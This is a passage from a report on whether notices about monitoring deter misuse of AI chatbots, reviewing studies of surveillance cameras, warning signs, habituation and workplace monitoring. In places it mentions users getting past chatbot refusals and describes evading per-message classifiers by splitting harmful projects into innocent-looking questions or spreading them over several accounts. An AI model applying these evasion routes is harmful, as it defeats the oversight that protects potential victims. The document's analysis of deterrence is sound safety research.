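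At the end of the survey, 97.8% of the second group recalled the AI label, but only 79.1% of the third group recalled the warning about persuasion. About a fifth of the third group had missed or forgotten the warning, even though it stayed on screen for the whole conversation. Ordinary users would probably do worse, because the researchers had screened out people who wrote incoherent answers or failed both attention checks.

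In the group that saw no notice, 29.5% falsely remembered seeing an AI label. A provider that asked users whether they had seen its monitoring notice could therefore greatly overestimate how many had. False memories of the more unusual message, a warning about persuasion, were rare. Only 1.4% of people who saw the plain AI label said they had also seen that warning.

The warning halved the chatbot's influence, while the AI label had little effect. The chatbot shifted opinions by an average of 12.6 points on a 100-point scale when people saw no notice, 13.1 points when they saw the label and 6.3 points when they saw the warning. Unlike the warning, the label gave people no new information, because almost everyone knew they were talking to an AI even without it.

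If users already assume that humans may read their chats, a notice saying so could be as ineffective as the AI label. A notice that also names the penalty for misuse is more likely to change their estimate of the risk. The experiment can't show whether such a notice would deter anyone, because its participants only had to resist an argument, while a deterred user has to give up something they want.

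### What happens when people see a notice repeatedly

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that their notice might lose its effect as users get used to it, a process psychologists call habituation. Habituation is a familiar problem with computer security warnings, and one group of researchers has measured it in the brain.

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while repeatedly showing them security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and declined further with later viewings. The drop was smaller for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time.

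Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed people for longer in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. In a five-day experiment that combined brain scans with eye tracking, attention to the warnings fell over the week but partly recovered between days. In a separate three-week experiment, people installing phone apps saw warnings about the permissions that each app requested. They heeded these warnings less over time, but the decline was substantially smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

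Timing also affects whether people pay attention to a warning. *More Harm Than Good?* (Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) found that 74% of people ignored a security message that appeared as they were about to close a web page, compared with 79% of those watching a video and 87% of those transferring a confirmation code. Users might likewise ignore a monitoring notice that pops up while they are writing a request. They would probably pay more attention if it appeared when they pressed send, as the students' privacy panel did.

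These experiments suggest that frequent users would soon stop noticing a banner shown in every chat. A warning that appears only after a suspicious request should stay noticeable for longer, because most people would rarely see it. Persistent violators and people whose harmless requests keep triggering the classifier would still see it often. Changing the design might slow habituation in both groups, but it would not make a warning more believable to someone whose request was harmless.

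Habituation matters less if the notice is meant to inform people. Users who no longer look at the banner may still remember and believe its message. But a notice meant to interrupt an impulse or remind people of a rule has to catch their attention each time.

### Whether users believe the threat

Distrust of AI companies may make a monitoring notice more believable. Gumusel and colleagues asked whether users were confident that chatbots handled their data securely and responsibly, and the average answer was only 1.98 out of 5. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), one participant wanted an independent body to confirm that a company had deleted chats as promised. Someone this sceptical would presumably readily believe a company that admitted to keeping and reading users' chats.

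Users probably find the threat of a penalty harder to believe than the monitoring itself. They can accept that a company stores everything and still doubt that anyone will act on one request among the chats of hundreds of millions of people. News of an arrest based on chatbot records might be more persuasive than a notice, at least to users who see their own plans as similar. After that, users' beliefs will depend increasingly on what happens to them when they break the rules.

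### How experience changes perceived risk

Research on crime suggests that people learn from being caught, but not very much. *Testing a Bayesian Learning Theory of Deterrence Among Serious Juvenile Offenders* (Anwar and Loughran, 2011) used repeated interviews with more than 1,300 young offenders in Philadelphia and Phoenix. The interviews covered how many crimes the offenders had committed, how often the police had arrested them and how likely they thought they were to be caught. Anwar and Loughran tested a model in which people combine their earlier estimate of the risk with what has happened to them since.

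They found that people who committed one crime and were arrested raised their estimate of the chance of being caught by 6.3%, compared with people who committed one and were not arrested. More experienced offenders reacted less to an arrest. An arrest for an aggressive crime also raised the perceived risk of being caught for crimes committed for money, though perhaps by slightly less. If AI users learn in the same way, a ban for harassment could make someone a little more wary of trying a scam.

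The more violations a user has seen, the less one more changes their estimate of the chance of a penalty. Suppose a new user reads a monitoring notice and comes to believe that 10% of violations lead to a penalty, about as firmly as if they had seen one penalty in ten violations. If the provider penalizes their first violation, their estimate rises to 2 in 11, or 18%. If nothing happens, it falls to 1 in 11, or 9%. Someone who has seen 10 penalties in 100 violations also starts at 10%, but one more violation moves their estimate only to 10.9% if it brings a penalty, or 9.9% if it doesn't.

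A late penalty does not restore the original fear. After 29 unpunished violations, the new user's estimate is down to 2.6%. A penalty for the thirtieth raises it only to 2 in 40, or 5%, half of what it was when the user first read the notice. A penalty for the first violation would have nearly doubled that initial estimate.

Many users have already had a chance to learn that little happens when they try to get around a refusal. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 28% of weekly users had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused, about half of them several times. They cited entertainment, curiosity about the chatbot's limits and a wish for specific information about equally often. One was writing a book with a gory scene, so not all of these attempts should count as misuse. But anyone who got past a refusal and kept their account had some evidence that the provider would tolerate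 it.

This learning depends on whether users know that the provider has caught them. Users rarely hear about a review, so those whom a reviewer decides not to ban will probably lower their estimate of the risk, even though the monitoring worked. A warning sent promptly would correct that impression with little effort from the provider. The warning would have to be accurate, because users who receive it for harmless requests would learn that it is a poor sign of whether they have broken a rule. Persistent violators will also learn if warnings never lead to a harsher penalty.

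## Cameras and warning signs in public places

People have had decades to learn how seriously to take surveillance cameras, far longer than they have had with warnings from AI systems. Criminologists have measured how crime changes after cameras are installed, mostly for theft, robbery, assault and drug offences. These crimes are more like using AI for fraud, which people plan for money, than like a student using it to write a forbidden essay. Cameras can help police catch offenders as well as warn them, so the few studies that separate these two effects are the most useful for judging a monitoring notice.

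### Forty years of camera studies

The largest review, *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019), combined 76 evaluations of closed-circuit television (CCTV). It included only studies that compared crime before and after cameras were installed, both in places that got them and in places that didn't. The table gives the review's results as percentages taken from the College of Policing's summary for British police, *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)* (2015, updated 2021).

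| Setting or type of crime | Evaluations | Change in crime relative to comparison areas |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76 | 13% lower |
| Car parks | 8 | 37% lower |
| Residential areas | 16 | 12% lower |
| Town and city centres | 33 | No significant change |
| Drug crime | 6 | 20% lower |
| Vehicle crime | 23 | 14% lower |
| Property crime | 22 | 14% lower |
| Violent crime | 29 | No significant change |

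Cameras worked better when someone was actively watching the screens, cutting crime by 15%. Where cameras only recorded footage for possible later use, *CCTV Toolkit technical report* (Gaffney, Jolliffe and White, 2023) reports the equivalent of a 2% drop, which could easily be chance. Schemes that added several other measures, such as better lighting and fencing, cut crime by 34%. Cameras alone cut it by about 8%, just short of statistical significance, and Piza and colleagues advise against using them on their own.

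An AI provider that stores every chat but reviews none is running something like a passive camera, so these figures suggest that its notice would deter little misuse. But the review compares different schemes in different places, and watched cameras may have had other advantages. For example, cameras reduced crime in Britain but had no significant effect in the United States, and none of the British evaluations is known to have involved passive cameras. An experiment in Newark, New Jersey, is better evidence that watching matters. *The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime* (Gómez, Mejía and Tobón, 2020) describes how researchers randomly assigned extra operators to some of the city's cameras, and violent crime and disorder fell around those cameras.

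The College of Policing rates the review's evidence on the overall effect as very strong, but Gaffney and colleagues rate the review "low" on a standard checklist, partly because it doesn't include a table describing the studies or assess how biased each might be. They still called it the best available evidence in June 2023. *The internationalisation of CCTV surveillance*, which draws on an updated database, again describes the reductions as modest and varying by country.

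Officials often put cameras where crime has recently been high, and crime in such places may fall anyway, which can bias estimates of the cameras' effect. Gill et al. found that vehicle crime in 58 London car parks fell by 73% after cameras were installed. It fell by 80% in the car parks with the most crime and by 37% in those with the least, though the smaller drop was not significant. Deterrence could explain that pattern, but so could crime returning to normal after some unusually bad months.

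Stricter studies rank places differently. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places* summarises a 2017 review by Alexandrie, who accepted only randomised trials and natural experiments, in which circumstances outside the researchers' control determine who gets cameras and when. Crime fell by 24% to 28% on public streets and in urban subway stations, but not in car parks, which had the largest drop in the bigger review. Alexandrie's review included only seven studies, so it doesn't settle whether cameras reduce crime in car parks. A Swedish overview, SNS's *What is the effect of police interventions and surveillance cameras on crime* (2024), reports similar reductions of 20% to 25% in urban areas, especially in theft.

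### Stockholm and Medellín

The Stockholm underground had no station cameras before 2006. From late that year to the end of 2008, the transit authority installed them in all its stations at different times. The order depended partly on how long each permit took, which varied from 48 to 184 days, and high-crime stations did not get cameras sooner. *The Effects of Surveillance Cameras on Crime* (Priks, 2015) compared changes in daily crime per passenger at stations with cameras to changes at stations that did not yet have them.

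Crime fell by about 25% in the city centre, or almost three crimes a month at an average station, but did not fall in the suburbs. Pickpocketing in the centre dropped by about 20%. Robbery seemed to drop by 60%, but robberies were rare and the effect disappeared in some versions of the analysis. Drug offences and assaults hardly changed. Priks suggests that professional pickpockets look out for camera signs, while people who are on drugs or in the middle of a fight do not.

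Cameras can sometimes deter impulsive behaviour, however. *Do Surveillance Cameras Affect Unruly Behavior* (Priks, 2014), an earlier study of Swedish football grounds, found about 65% less unruly behaviour among spectators when stadiums had cameras. Spectators may have more time than people fighting on a platform to remember that a camera is pointing at them.

Priks gives two reasons for thinking that the underground cameras deterred offenders rather than simply helping police remove them. Crime fell as soon as the cameras were installed, before police had time to make many arrests. Pickpockets also often receive only a fine, so arrests would not have kept them off the platforms for long. He also found that crime had not begun to fall during the 18 months before installation.

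The lack of effect in the suburbs is harder to explain. Gangs of pickpockets prefer the crowded centre, so there may have been fewer thieves to deter in the suburbs. But guards and police also patrol closer to the central stations, and call-centre officers can use the cameras to direct guards to a crime. Priks cannot tell which explanation is right. If the second is right, cameras deter thieves only where somebody can respond in time.

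In early 2013, the authorities in Medellín, Colombia, chose 587 sites for new cameras. Over the next two years they installed cameras at 448 of them, in an order that depended on permits, power connections and other practical matters. They kept the number of operators at 12 per shift, so the number of cameras per operator rose from about 32 to 69. This made an operator much less likely to be looking at the right screen when a crime happened.

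Gómez and colleagues divided the area around the sites into squares 70 metres wide. They compared squares within 120 metres of a new camera, about as far as an operator could see clearly, with squares that had no camera within 300 metres. Reported crime fell by 19% near the cameras. Property crime fell by 17% and violent crime by 26%, although the large review had found no effect on violent crime.

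Gómez and colleagues conclude that the cameras reduced crime by deterring offenders rather than by helping police catch them. Arrests did not change significantly overall, and within 60 metres of a camera they fell by about 11%. There was also little time for footage to lead to convictions. Crime within 60 metres fell by 26%, more than arrests did, so the chance of arrest per crime there may have risen slightly, but the arrest figures are too imprecise to be sure.

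This is one of the more encouraging results for an AI provider, because it suggests that making monitoring more visible can deter people even if the provider hires no more reviewers. It is hard to reconcile with the finding that passive cameras do almost nothing. Perhaps offenders in Medellín knew that police operators watched the screens but did not know how many screens each operator had to watch. If so, the result might depend on keeping some real monitoring in place and not publishing how limited it is.

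### A sign without a new camera

Swedish law requires clear signs wherever cameras operate, so stations in Stockholm had signs at every entrance and on the platforms. Priks contrasts this with Montreal, where a pilot project put cameras but no signs in 13 of 54 underground stations and researchers found no deterrent effect. The comparison is weak because the Montreal project favoured large stations with a lot of crime. Chatbot users have no camera to notice, so they know about monitoring only if the provider or somebody else tells them.

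Few studies isolate the effect of warning signs. In 14 of the evaluations that Piza and colleagues reviewed, the authorities added signs or flashing lights to the cameras, so the results can't show what signs would do alone. Nettle, Nott and Bateson (2012) came closer in *‘Cycle Thieves, We Are Watching You’*, a small study at Newcastle University in northern England. They put up large signs at three places on campus where thieves had stolen many bicycles. Each sign showed a pair of staring male eyes, the words "Cycle Thieves: We Are Watching You", the name "Operation Crackdown" and the local police logo. The university already had cameras and security patrols, and it didn't change them during the study.

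Thieves took 39 bicycles from the three places in the year before the signs went up and 15 in the year after, a drop of 62%. Thefts on the rest of the campus rose from 31 to 51, so the campus total barely changed, from 70 to 66. The totals leave out two later thefts with no recorded location.

Nettle and colleagues express the effect of the signs as an odds ratio, which divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, so that 1 means no difference. Here it is (39 × 51) ÷ (15 × 31), or 4.28. An earlier review of 41 camera evaluations had found an average of 1.19. But as Nettle and colleagues acknowledge, if a thief moves from a signed rack to an unsigned one, this calculation counts the move twice, as one fewer theft at the first rack and one more at the second. A university that looked only at the odds ratio would think the signs worked far better than cameras, even though its students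 were losing almost as many bicycles as before.

Part of the drop at the signed racks may also have been a return to normal. Those three places had accounted for 56% of thefts in the year before the signs, compared with nearly half over the previous few years. But their share afterwards was 23%, so a return to normal can't explain much of the change.

Most of the extra thefts occurred in 14 places where no one had reported a theft the year before. Those places lost 21 bicycles, while the unsigned places that had lost 31 the year before lost 30. In the four-option model, these thieves could move with very little effort to an almost perfect substitute, an equally good bicycle a few hundred metres away with no sign above it.

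### Do pictures of eyes matter?

The Newcastle study can't show whether thieves reacted to the eyes, the words or the police logo. If they reacted mainly to the eyes, the result would have little relevance to a written notice in a chatbot. Some psychologists think images of eyes trigger an automatic feeling of being watched, even in people who know a picture can't see them.

Reviews of this "watching eyes" effect disagree. *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior* (2019) combined 15 experiments with 2,035 participants and found that images of eyes reduced the risk of antisocial behaviour by 35%. The British Psychological Society describes two analyses that found no effect of such images on generosity. One pooled 26 experiments with 2,700 participants and looked at how much people gave, and the other pooled 27 experiments with nearly 20,000 participants and looked at whether they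 gave anything.

These findings could all be right, since an image might discourage bad behaviour without encouraging generosity. Nettle (2022), in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, also argues that the negative results come mainly from artificial games, where a picture can add little because participants already know that researchers are observing them. He expects an effect in everyday settings where few real people are around and nobody knows that an experiment is under way. Nettle helped run some of the best-known field experiments, so he has a stake in the matter, but a failed replication gives his objection some support. *No effect of ‘watching eyes’* had 355 people play a game about sharing money. Those in the public condition felt more observed but gave no more. If actual observation made no difference to giving in that game, the game was a poor test of whether pictures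 could.

The dispute does not rule out the simpler explanation of the Newcastle result. A thief who reads that the police are watching a rack may reasonably suspect a hidden camera or extra patrols. A chatbot user could make the same kind of inference from a monitoring notice that has no picture of eyes.

### How people adapt

If thieves inferred from the signs that there were hidden patrols, they might have stopped believing this once nothing happened. Nettle and colleagues found no evidence of such a change within a year. The racks with signs lost eight bicycles in the first six months and seven in the next six. But the researchers didn't know how many thieves there were. If most thieves visited the campus only once, they were seeing the signs for the first time, and the figures don't show how a regular thief would have adapted.

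The effect of cameras on crime has lasted in some places and faded in others. In Stockholm the drop in crime lasted, and in Medellín the effect grew over time. In Burnley, a town in northern England, Armitage, Smyth and Pease found that cameras cut crime but became somewhat less effective over time. Evaluations in the large review followed crime for an average of only 17 months, which is too short to rule out a slow decline.

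*Can place-based crime prevention impacts be sustained over long durations* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2025) followed Newark's cameras for 11 years. The effect on car theft was at first too small to be statistically clear, became clear after several years and then faded. By contrast, the police crackdowns that Sherman studied mostly worked at once. Car thieves in Newark may have needed time to learn that the cameras mattered.

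Many drivers brake as they approach a fixed speed camera and accelerate once they have passed it, which traffic researchers call the kangaroo effect. The camera measures speed at one known point, so drivers only need to obey the limit there to avoid a fine. Average-speed cameras time each car between two points, so a driver who slows down at both cameras but speeds between them can still be fined.

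A warning triggered by particular words in a single message has the same weakness as a fixed speed camera. Users can learn what triggers it and change only that message, as drivers slow down only near the camera. Reviewing a whole account is more like measuring a driver's average speed between two cameras. If someone splits a harmful project into innocent-looking questions, each might get past the classifier, but a summary of the account, like those Anthropic produces, could still reveal the pattern. The user could respond by spreading the questions over several accounts, much as a driver could leave the road before the second camera.

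Public cameras also have blind spots that offenders can learn. Gaffney and colleagues describe an evaluation of 13 English schemes in which operators thought people could easily avoid cameras that rotated automatically. Several schemes recorded poorly at night. In many control rooms, staff who saw a crime had no direct line to the police and had to call the emergency number, with no priority. Offenders who noticed slow responses would have had good reason to stop worrying about the cameras.

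### Does crime move or fall nearby too?

The near-total displacement in Newcastle is unusual. Of the 50 studies in the large review that could check neighbouring areas, only six found that crime had moved there, while fifteen found that it fell there too. Criminologists call such a fall a diffusion of benefits, and it could happen if offenders aren't sure where the surveillance ends. Armitage and colleagues found some diffusion in Burnley. *Measuring Potential Diffusion of Benefits and Crime Displacement Near Public Surveillance Systems* (2011) found no displacement in Baltimore, Chicago or Washington, and its more rigorous analyses found no benefit nearby either.

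In Stockholm, Priks estimates that about 15% of the prevented crime moved to the area just outside the stations, where the authorities did not allow cameras. He urges caution because the police recorded only about 1,000 crimes there. Most of the prevented crime did not move to that area. Pickpockets need crowds, and it is harder to find a crowd outside a station than to find another bicycle on a campus.

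The clear boundary may also have mattered in Newcastle. Nettle and colleagues suggest that each sign seemed to refer to one place, so thieves may have thought they only needed to get out of sight of the sign. They propose putting signs at every rack, which might reduce thefts across the campus or send the thieves into town. By the same reasoning, a notice beside only certain features of an AI service could push misuse into other features, while a notice covering the whole service would give users fewer clues about where to go instead.

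Studies can easily miss displacement. Gómez and colleagues found no clear sign of it in Medellín, but they note that it would be hard to detect. If two crimes a month leave one square and spread evenly over the eight around it, each gains only a quarter of a crime a month. Offenders who travel across the city or switch to a different crime are even harder to trace. The finding that displacement is uncommon therefore applies mainly to the streets next to the cameras.

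### From streets to chat services

A chat service can monitor its users more completely than a city can monitor its streets. A camera may point the wrong way or have its view blocked, but the provider's servers receive every word and a classifier can examine all of them. The College of Policing reports that schemes with more camera coverage tended to reduce crime more. The provider can also respond faster than Stockholm's guards, because the model can refuse a request before the user gets any help.

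Chatbot users are harder to identify than people in a public place. Cameras at a station can record a pickpocket's face, and guards can stop him on the platform. A chatbot user may be in another country and have given only a disposable email address, which leaves the provider with a full record of the requests but little idea who made them. Users who pay by card, or who log in through an employer or university, have more reason to fear a monitoring notice, so the camera findings probably apply better to them.

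Priks argues that cameras deter pickpockets partly because victims report thefts and the police can then look for them in the footage. In a drug deal, neither side calls the police. Much misuse of AI is similar when it happens, because the user wants the answer and no victim is present. This would predict a weaker deterrent effect in both cases, although in the large review drug crime fell more than property crime. Only six evaluations measured drug crime, and in Stockholm it didn't fall at all.

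The lack of victims also makes the results harder to measure. Nettle and colleagues could see that thefts had moved because cyclists reported stolen bicycles wherever they had parked them. If a monitoring notice drove fraudsters from ChatGPT to a model on their own computers, OpenAI would see only the drop in misuse on ChatGPT. People who lost money to the fraud might report it, but they would rarely know which model wrote the messages.

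## Monitoring at work

Employees should be easier to deter than anonymous chatbot users, because a manager who finds a theft in the sales records can usually tell who committed it. Workplace studies cover misconduct such as theft, faked donations, skipped hand-washing and misuse of company computers. Most test monitoring that staff knew about, so they rarely separate the effect of telling people they are monitored from the effect of the monitoring itself.

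### Theft in American restaurants

Waiters have several ways of stealing from the till. In the "wagon wheel" scam, a customer pays for a drink, and the waiter then moves it on the computer to the bill of a new table that has ordered the same thing. The waiter reprints the first bill without the drink and keeps the difference. Other waiters cancel a sale as a mistake, or mark a meal as free, after the customer has paid.

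*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied Restaurant Guard, a program that searches sales records for six tricks of this kind and sends managers a weekly report naming the servers. The data covered 392 restaurants in five chains between March 2010 and February 2012. The supplier's installation schedule, rather than the amount of theft, seems to have determined when each restaurant got the software, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had it with those still waiting for it.

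The supplier also ran its program on old sales records, which revealed thefts from before managers received any reports, so theft could be measured the same way before and after the reports began. An AI provider could similarly run one unchanged classifier on conversations from before and after it introduced a monitoring notice, though the classifier would still miss users who had learned to disguise their requests.

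Detected theft fell by about $24 a week per restaurant, or 22%. The drop grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third, but the monthly figures cover different groups of restaurants because some had less than three months of data. Weekly revenue rose by $2,975, about 7%, and average tips rose by 0.3 percentage points.

The rise in revenue was more than 120 times the drop in detected theft. Pierce and colleagues think waiters worked harder for tips because they could no longer steal so easily. The software reports only blatant theft, so some of the extra revenue may also be money that waiters had been stealing undetected. The chains introduced weekly productivity rankings of waiters at the same time, which could also have raised sales. But bartenders, who were not ranked, had similar gains in sales and tips, though the drop in their theft was less certain.

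More than three quarters of the detectable theft continued, perhaps because the penalties were weak. A few managers said they fired the thieves they identified, but most were reluctant to, because training new staff is expensive and they would have had to replace a large share of their workers. Most seem to have announced the software or let the news slip in conversation. If so, the warning may have caused much of the drop in theft. Pierce and colleagues based this explanation partly on interviews and call it largely speculative, and they did not compare restaurants where managers told staff about the software with restaurants where they didn't.

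The drop in theft came from servers who kept their jobs, whose detected thefts fell by 5 or 6 cents an hour. But the software also seems to have driven some thieves away. After the installation, servers with detectable past thefts became more likely to leave, while other servers became less likely to. The thieves' departures did not cluster in the two weeks after a report, so managers probably weren't firing them. Pierce and colleagues suspect the thieves went to restaurants where stealing was easier, which would be displacement.

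Waiters who stayed could have switched to other ways of stealing. The software does not detect theft of food and drink from the storeroom, and it ignores small or occasional transfers to avoid accusing innocent staff. The 22% figure therefore measures the fall in only one visible kind of theft, and total theft could have fallen by more or less than that.

### Call centres and hospitals

Pierce and colleagues relied on the timing of installations. They credit an earlier study of telephone fundraisers, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues' *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), with the advantage of a true experimental design. Callers could report donations that nobody had promised, and the company deliberately varied how closely it checked. A significant share of callers faked more donations when checks were rarer, as deterrence theory predicts, but a substantial share did not respond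 to the changes. Callers who took advantage of lax checks tended to think the employer treated them badly.

An average effect can therefore hide very different reactions. Some callers presumably would not have faked donations even if nobody had checked, so monitoring could not reduce their cheating. A monitoring notice would likewise not change the behaviour of many AI users, either because they never intended misuse or because they intend to continue misusing the system regardless.

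Monitoring can also improve compliance with a rule that people break through haste or forgetfulness. Hospital staff often wash their hands less than half the times they should. In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, Staats, Dai and colleagues followed 71 hospital units for three and a half years to examine a system that used radio tags to record whether each person washed their hands. The study covered more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*.

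Hand-washing increased sharply when individual monitoring began, then gradually declined. It increased more in units that had complied better beforehand. When some units later stopped monitoring, compliance fell below its original level.

One explanation for this last result is that staff had come to see hand-washing as something they did for the sensors rather than as part of good care. But the hospitals did not choose at random which units would stop monitoring. If they stopped it where managers had lost interest in hygiene, compliance might have fallen there anyway. If the first explanation is right, an AI provider has a reason not to try out a monitoring notice for a few months and then remove it. Users who had followed a rule because they thought it was right might start to follow it only when someone was watching.

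### The average effect of monitoring

Monitoring may work unusually well in restaurants and hospitals because the employer wanted to change one well-defined behaviour. Employers more often monitor work in general, by tracking keystrokes, calls or location. Two meta-analyses combine the results of many studies of this kind. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) pooled 73 samples with 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled 70 samples, many of which were probably also in the first meta-analysis.

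The table gives their results as correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. A positive number means monitored workers had more of the outcome than others.

| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Performance, all kinds | 0.05 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
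| Counterproductive behaviour | — | 0.09 |

Ravid and colleagues found a small improvement (0.11) when they looked only at how well people did their main tasks. In the final version of their analysis, published in 2022, they found no evidence that monitoring improves performance.

The last row is the most relevant to misuse. Counterproductive behaviour means breaking an organisation's rules on purpose, for example by wasting its resources, working slowly or humiliating colleagues. Monitored workers did slightly more of it. If an employer monitored half its staff and ranked everyone by how often they broke rules, a correlation of 0.09 would mean that about 54% of the monitored workers were in the worse half, compared with 46% of the others.

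This average comes from only 11 samples, and the true effect seems to vary a lot between workplaces. If the effects follow a bell curve with the spread Siegel and colleagues estimate, monitored workers would break fewer rules in nearly three workplaces out of ten. The data in all 11 samples came from employees' reports about themselves or their colleagues. Only one sample came from a laboratory, and much of the rest compared workers who were already monitored with workers who were not. Employers may monitor more closely where people already break rules, which would produce the same correlation even if monitoring had no effect.

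Siegel and colleagues also left out the hand-washing studies, because washing hands is a single behaviour and most work is not. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it removed some of the best evidence that narrowly targeted monitoring works. A provider that scans for known abuse images is closer to the hospitals in those studies, because its monitoring is also narrow, while a provider that enforces a long list of loosely worded rules is closer to the average employer.

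### Openness and stated purpose

Some of the studies that Ravid and colleagues pooled compared ways of monitoring people and had no unmonitored group. These studies come closest to testing the effect of a notice, because some of them varied how much employers told staff about the monitoring. More openness was associated with greater job satisfaction (0.38), a stronger feeling that the organisation supported its staff (0.37) and a stronger sense of fairness (0.22). Workers who had some control over the monitoring also thought it fairer (0.26).

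Openness about monitoring had no clear effect on performance. Ravid and colleagues had too few studies to test its effect on stress, and they did not look at rule-breaking. Their results suggest that employees resent monitoring less when they know about it, but they could still break as many rules.

The evidence is less consistent on whether the reason for monitoring matters. Ravid and colleagues found that people did their main tasks slightly better when the employer monitored them to assess performance or prevent losses (0.08), and better still when the reason was safety or administration (0.20). They found no improvement when the employer gave no reason. Siegel and colleagues saw no such pattern. The correlation between monitoring and performance was 0.03 when employers gave no reason and −0.04 when they said the aim was to maintain performance, and neither figure differed clearly from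 zero. These results don't show that an AI provider would reduce misuse by explaining why it reads conversations, though it might still want to explain.

### Why monitored workers might break more rules

Monitoring could backfire for at least two reasons. Siegel and colleagues discuss one based on fairness between employer and employee, in which workers who take monitoring as a sign of distrust may treat the employer badly in return.

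Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022) argue in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* that people who know they are being monitored feel less responsible for their own conduct, as if that responsibility had passed to whoever is watching. They then do things they would otherwise consider immoral. On this account, monitoring can have this effect even on someone who bears the employer no grudge.

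Thiel and colleagues first surveyed more than 100 American employees, some of them monitored at work and some not. According to a summary by the Advisory Board (2022), the monitored employees were much more likely to take unscheduled breaks, ignore instructions, damage property, steal office supplies and work slowly on purpose. The researchers recognised that this shows only a correlation. Rule-breaking may lead employers to monitor, or monitored jobs may be worse paid or more tedious, which could itself make people break rules.

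The researchers therefore ran an experiment with another 200 American employees. Participants completed a series of tasks, and the researchers told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. Everyone had a chance to cheat, and those who thought they were being watched cheated more. Because the two groups were otherwise treated the same, the statement about surveillance is the most likely cause of the difference.

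The experiment is more relevant to monitoring notices than most workplace research because it varied what people believed about being watched. But it was small. With 100 people in each group, and about half of them cheating, the groups' cheating rates would need to differ by around 14 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it.

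What participants expected to happen if the researchers caught them also matters. People are unlikely to lose a job for cheating on a research task. In the four-option model, the announcement may have raised the perceived risk p while the sanction s stayed close to zero, so participants had little to fear. Waiters monitored by the restaurant software faced a more serious potential loss, even if managers rarely imposed it, and theft fell.

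A weaker conscience would raise b, the benefit of misuse, because guilt would take less away from it. The notice in the earlier example raised the expected penalty for open misuse from 1 to 10, so it would make open misuse more attractive to the curious user than before only if b also rose from 5 to more than 14. If a vaguer notice raised the perceived risk only from 1% to 2%, the expected penalty would go up by 1, and b would only have to exceed 6. If Thiel and colleagues are right, a notice is most likely to backfire when it tells users that someone is watching but gives them no reason to expect a penalty.

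The restaurant results and the survey may also be compatible because they measured different misconduct. Restaurant Guard checked for six ways of stealing money, while the survey covered breaks, damage and stolen supplies, which the software could not detect. Waiters might have stolen less money but more supplies. The higher tips are some evidence that they didn't behave worse in general, since customers rarely reward deliberately slow work.

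The evidence that monitoring increased cheating is stronger than the evidence that it did so by making people feel less responsible. The experiment varied surveillance at random, but not people's sense of responsibility. Someone who has just cheated may say afterwards that they did not feel responsible, as an excuse. A stronger test would randomly remind some monitored people that the choice is theirs and see whether the extra cheating disappeared.

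Fair treatment seems to reduce the problem. Thiel and colleagues report, in an article republished by EQ Consultants, that employees who felt fairly treated were less likely to lose their sense of agency under monitoring. This fits the call-centre experiment, in which the callers who exploited lax checks tended to be those who thought badly of the employer. In a later article, *Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust*, Thiel, McClean and colleagues (2024) found that employees performed worse and broke more rules when supervisors used monitoring to control them than when supervisors used the data to help them improve.

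### Human and automated monitoring

A monitoring notice can mention automated checks or human reviewers. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments, with almost 1,200 people in total, on whether this difference matters. Participants recalled a time when someone or something had monitored them, came up with ideas while a person or an algorithm evaluated them, or imagined working in a call centre.

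People generally felt less free when an algorithm monitored them than when a human did. They also criticised the algorithm more, and in the two experiments with a real task they produced fewer or weaker ideas. In the two experiments that measured resistance, they reported a stronger intention to resist. When the researchers said the algorithm was meant to help workers develop rather than to judge them, people felt less constrained and less inclined to resist.

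Resistance here mostly meant what people said they had wanted or would want to do. That could include complaining or quitting, which are very different from fraud. The experiments also compared two kinds of monitoring only with each other, so they can't show whether either prevents misconduct better than no monitoring. They suggest that "our automated systems scan your messages" could annoy ordinary users more than "our staff may review your messages", although the second might worry people more about their privacy. Researchers have made a similar comparison with online workers, which belongs with the direct evidence on AI systems.

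### Misuse of company computers

The workplace research closest to AI misuse is about employees who break the rules on company computers. In *User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse*, D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta (2009) surveyed 269 computer users at eight companies. They asked participants how aware they were of security policies, training and computer monitoring. Participants also read short stories about misuse, such as someone looking at data without permission, and said how likely they would be to do the same.

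People who were more aware of the three measures expected punishment to be more certain and more severe, and those who expected severe punishment were less inclined to misuse the systems. Severity mattered more than certainty, which is the reverse of what Nagin and Tyler conclude from research on crime. The difference may be real, because a serious penalty at work usually means losing a job, while most of Nagin's evidence on severity concerns making long prison sentences longer. The effect of expected punishment also varied with people's moral views, so the same notice could affect two employees differently.

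The survey measured awareness and intentions at the same time, so it can't show that one caused the other. Careful employees may pay more attention to security policies and also be less likely to misuse a computer even without monitoring. Employees asked about breaking their employer's rules also have a reason to give the safe answer, particularly if they have just told the researchers that the company monitors its computers.

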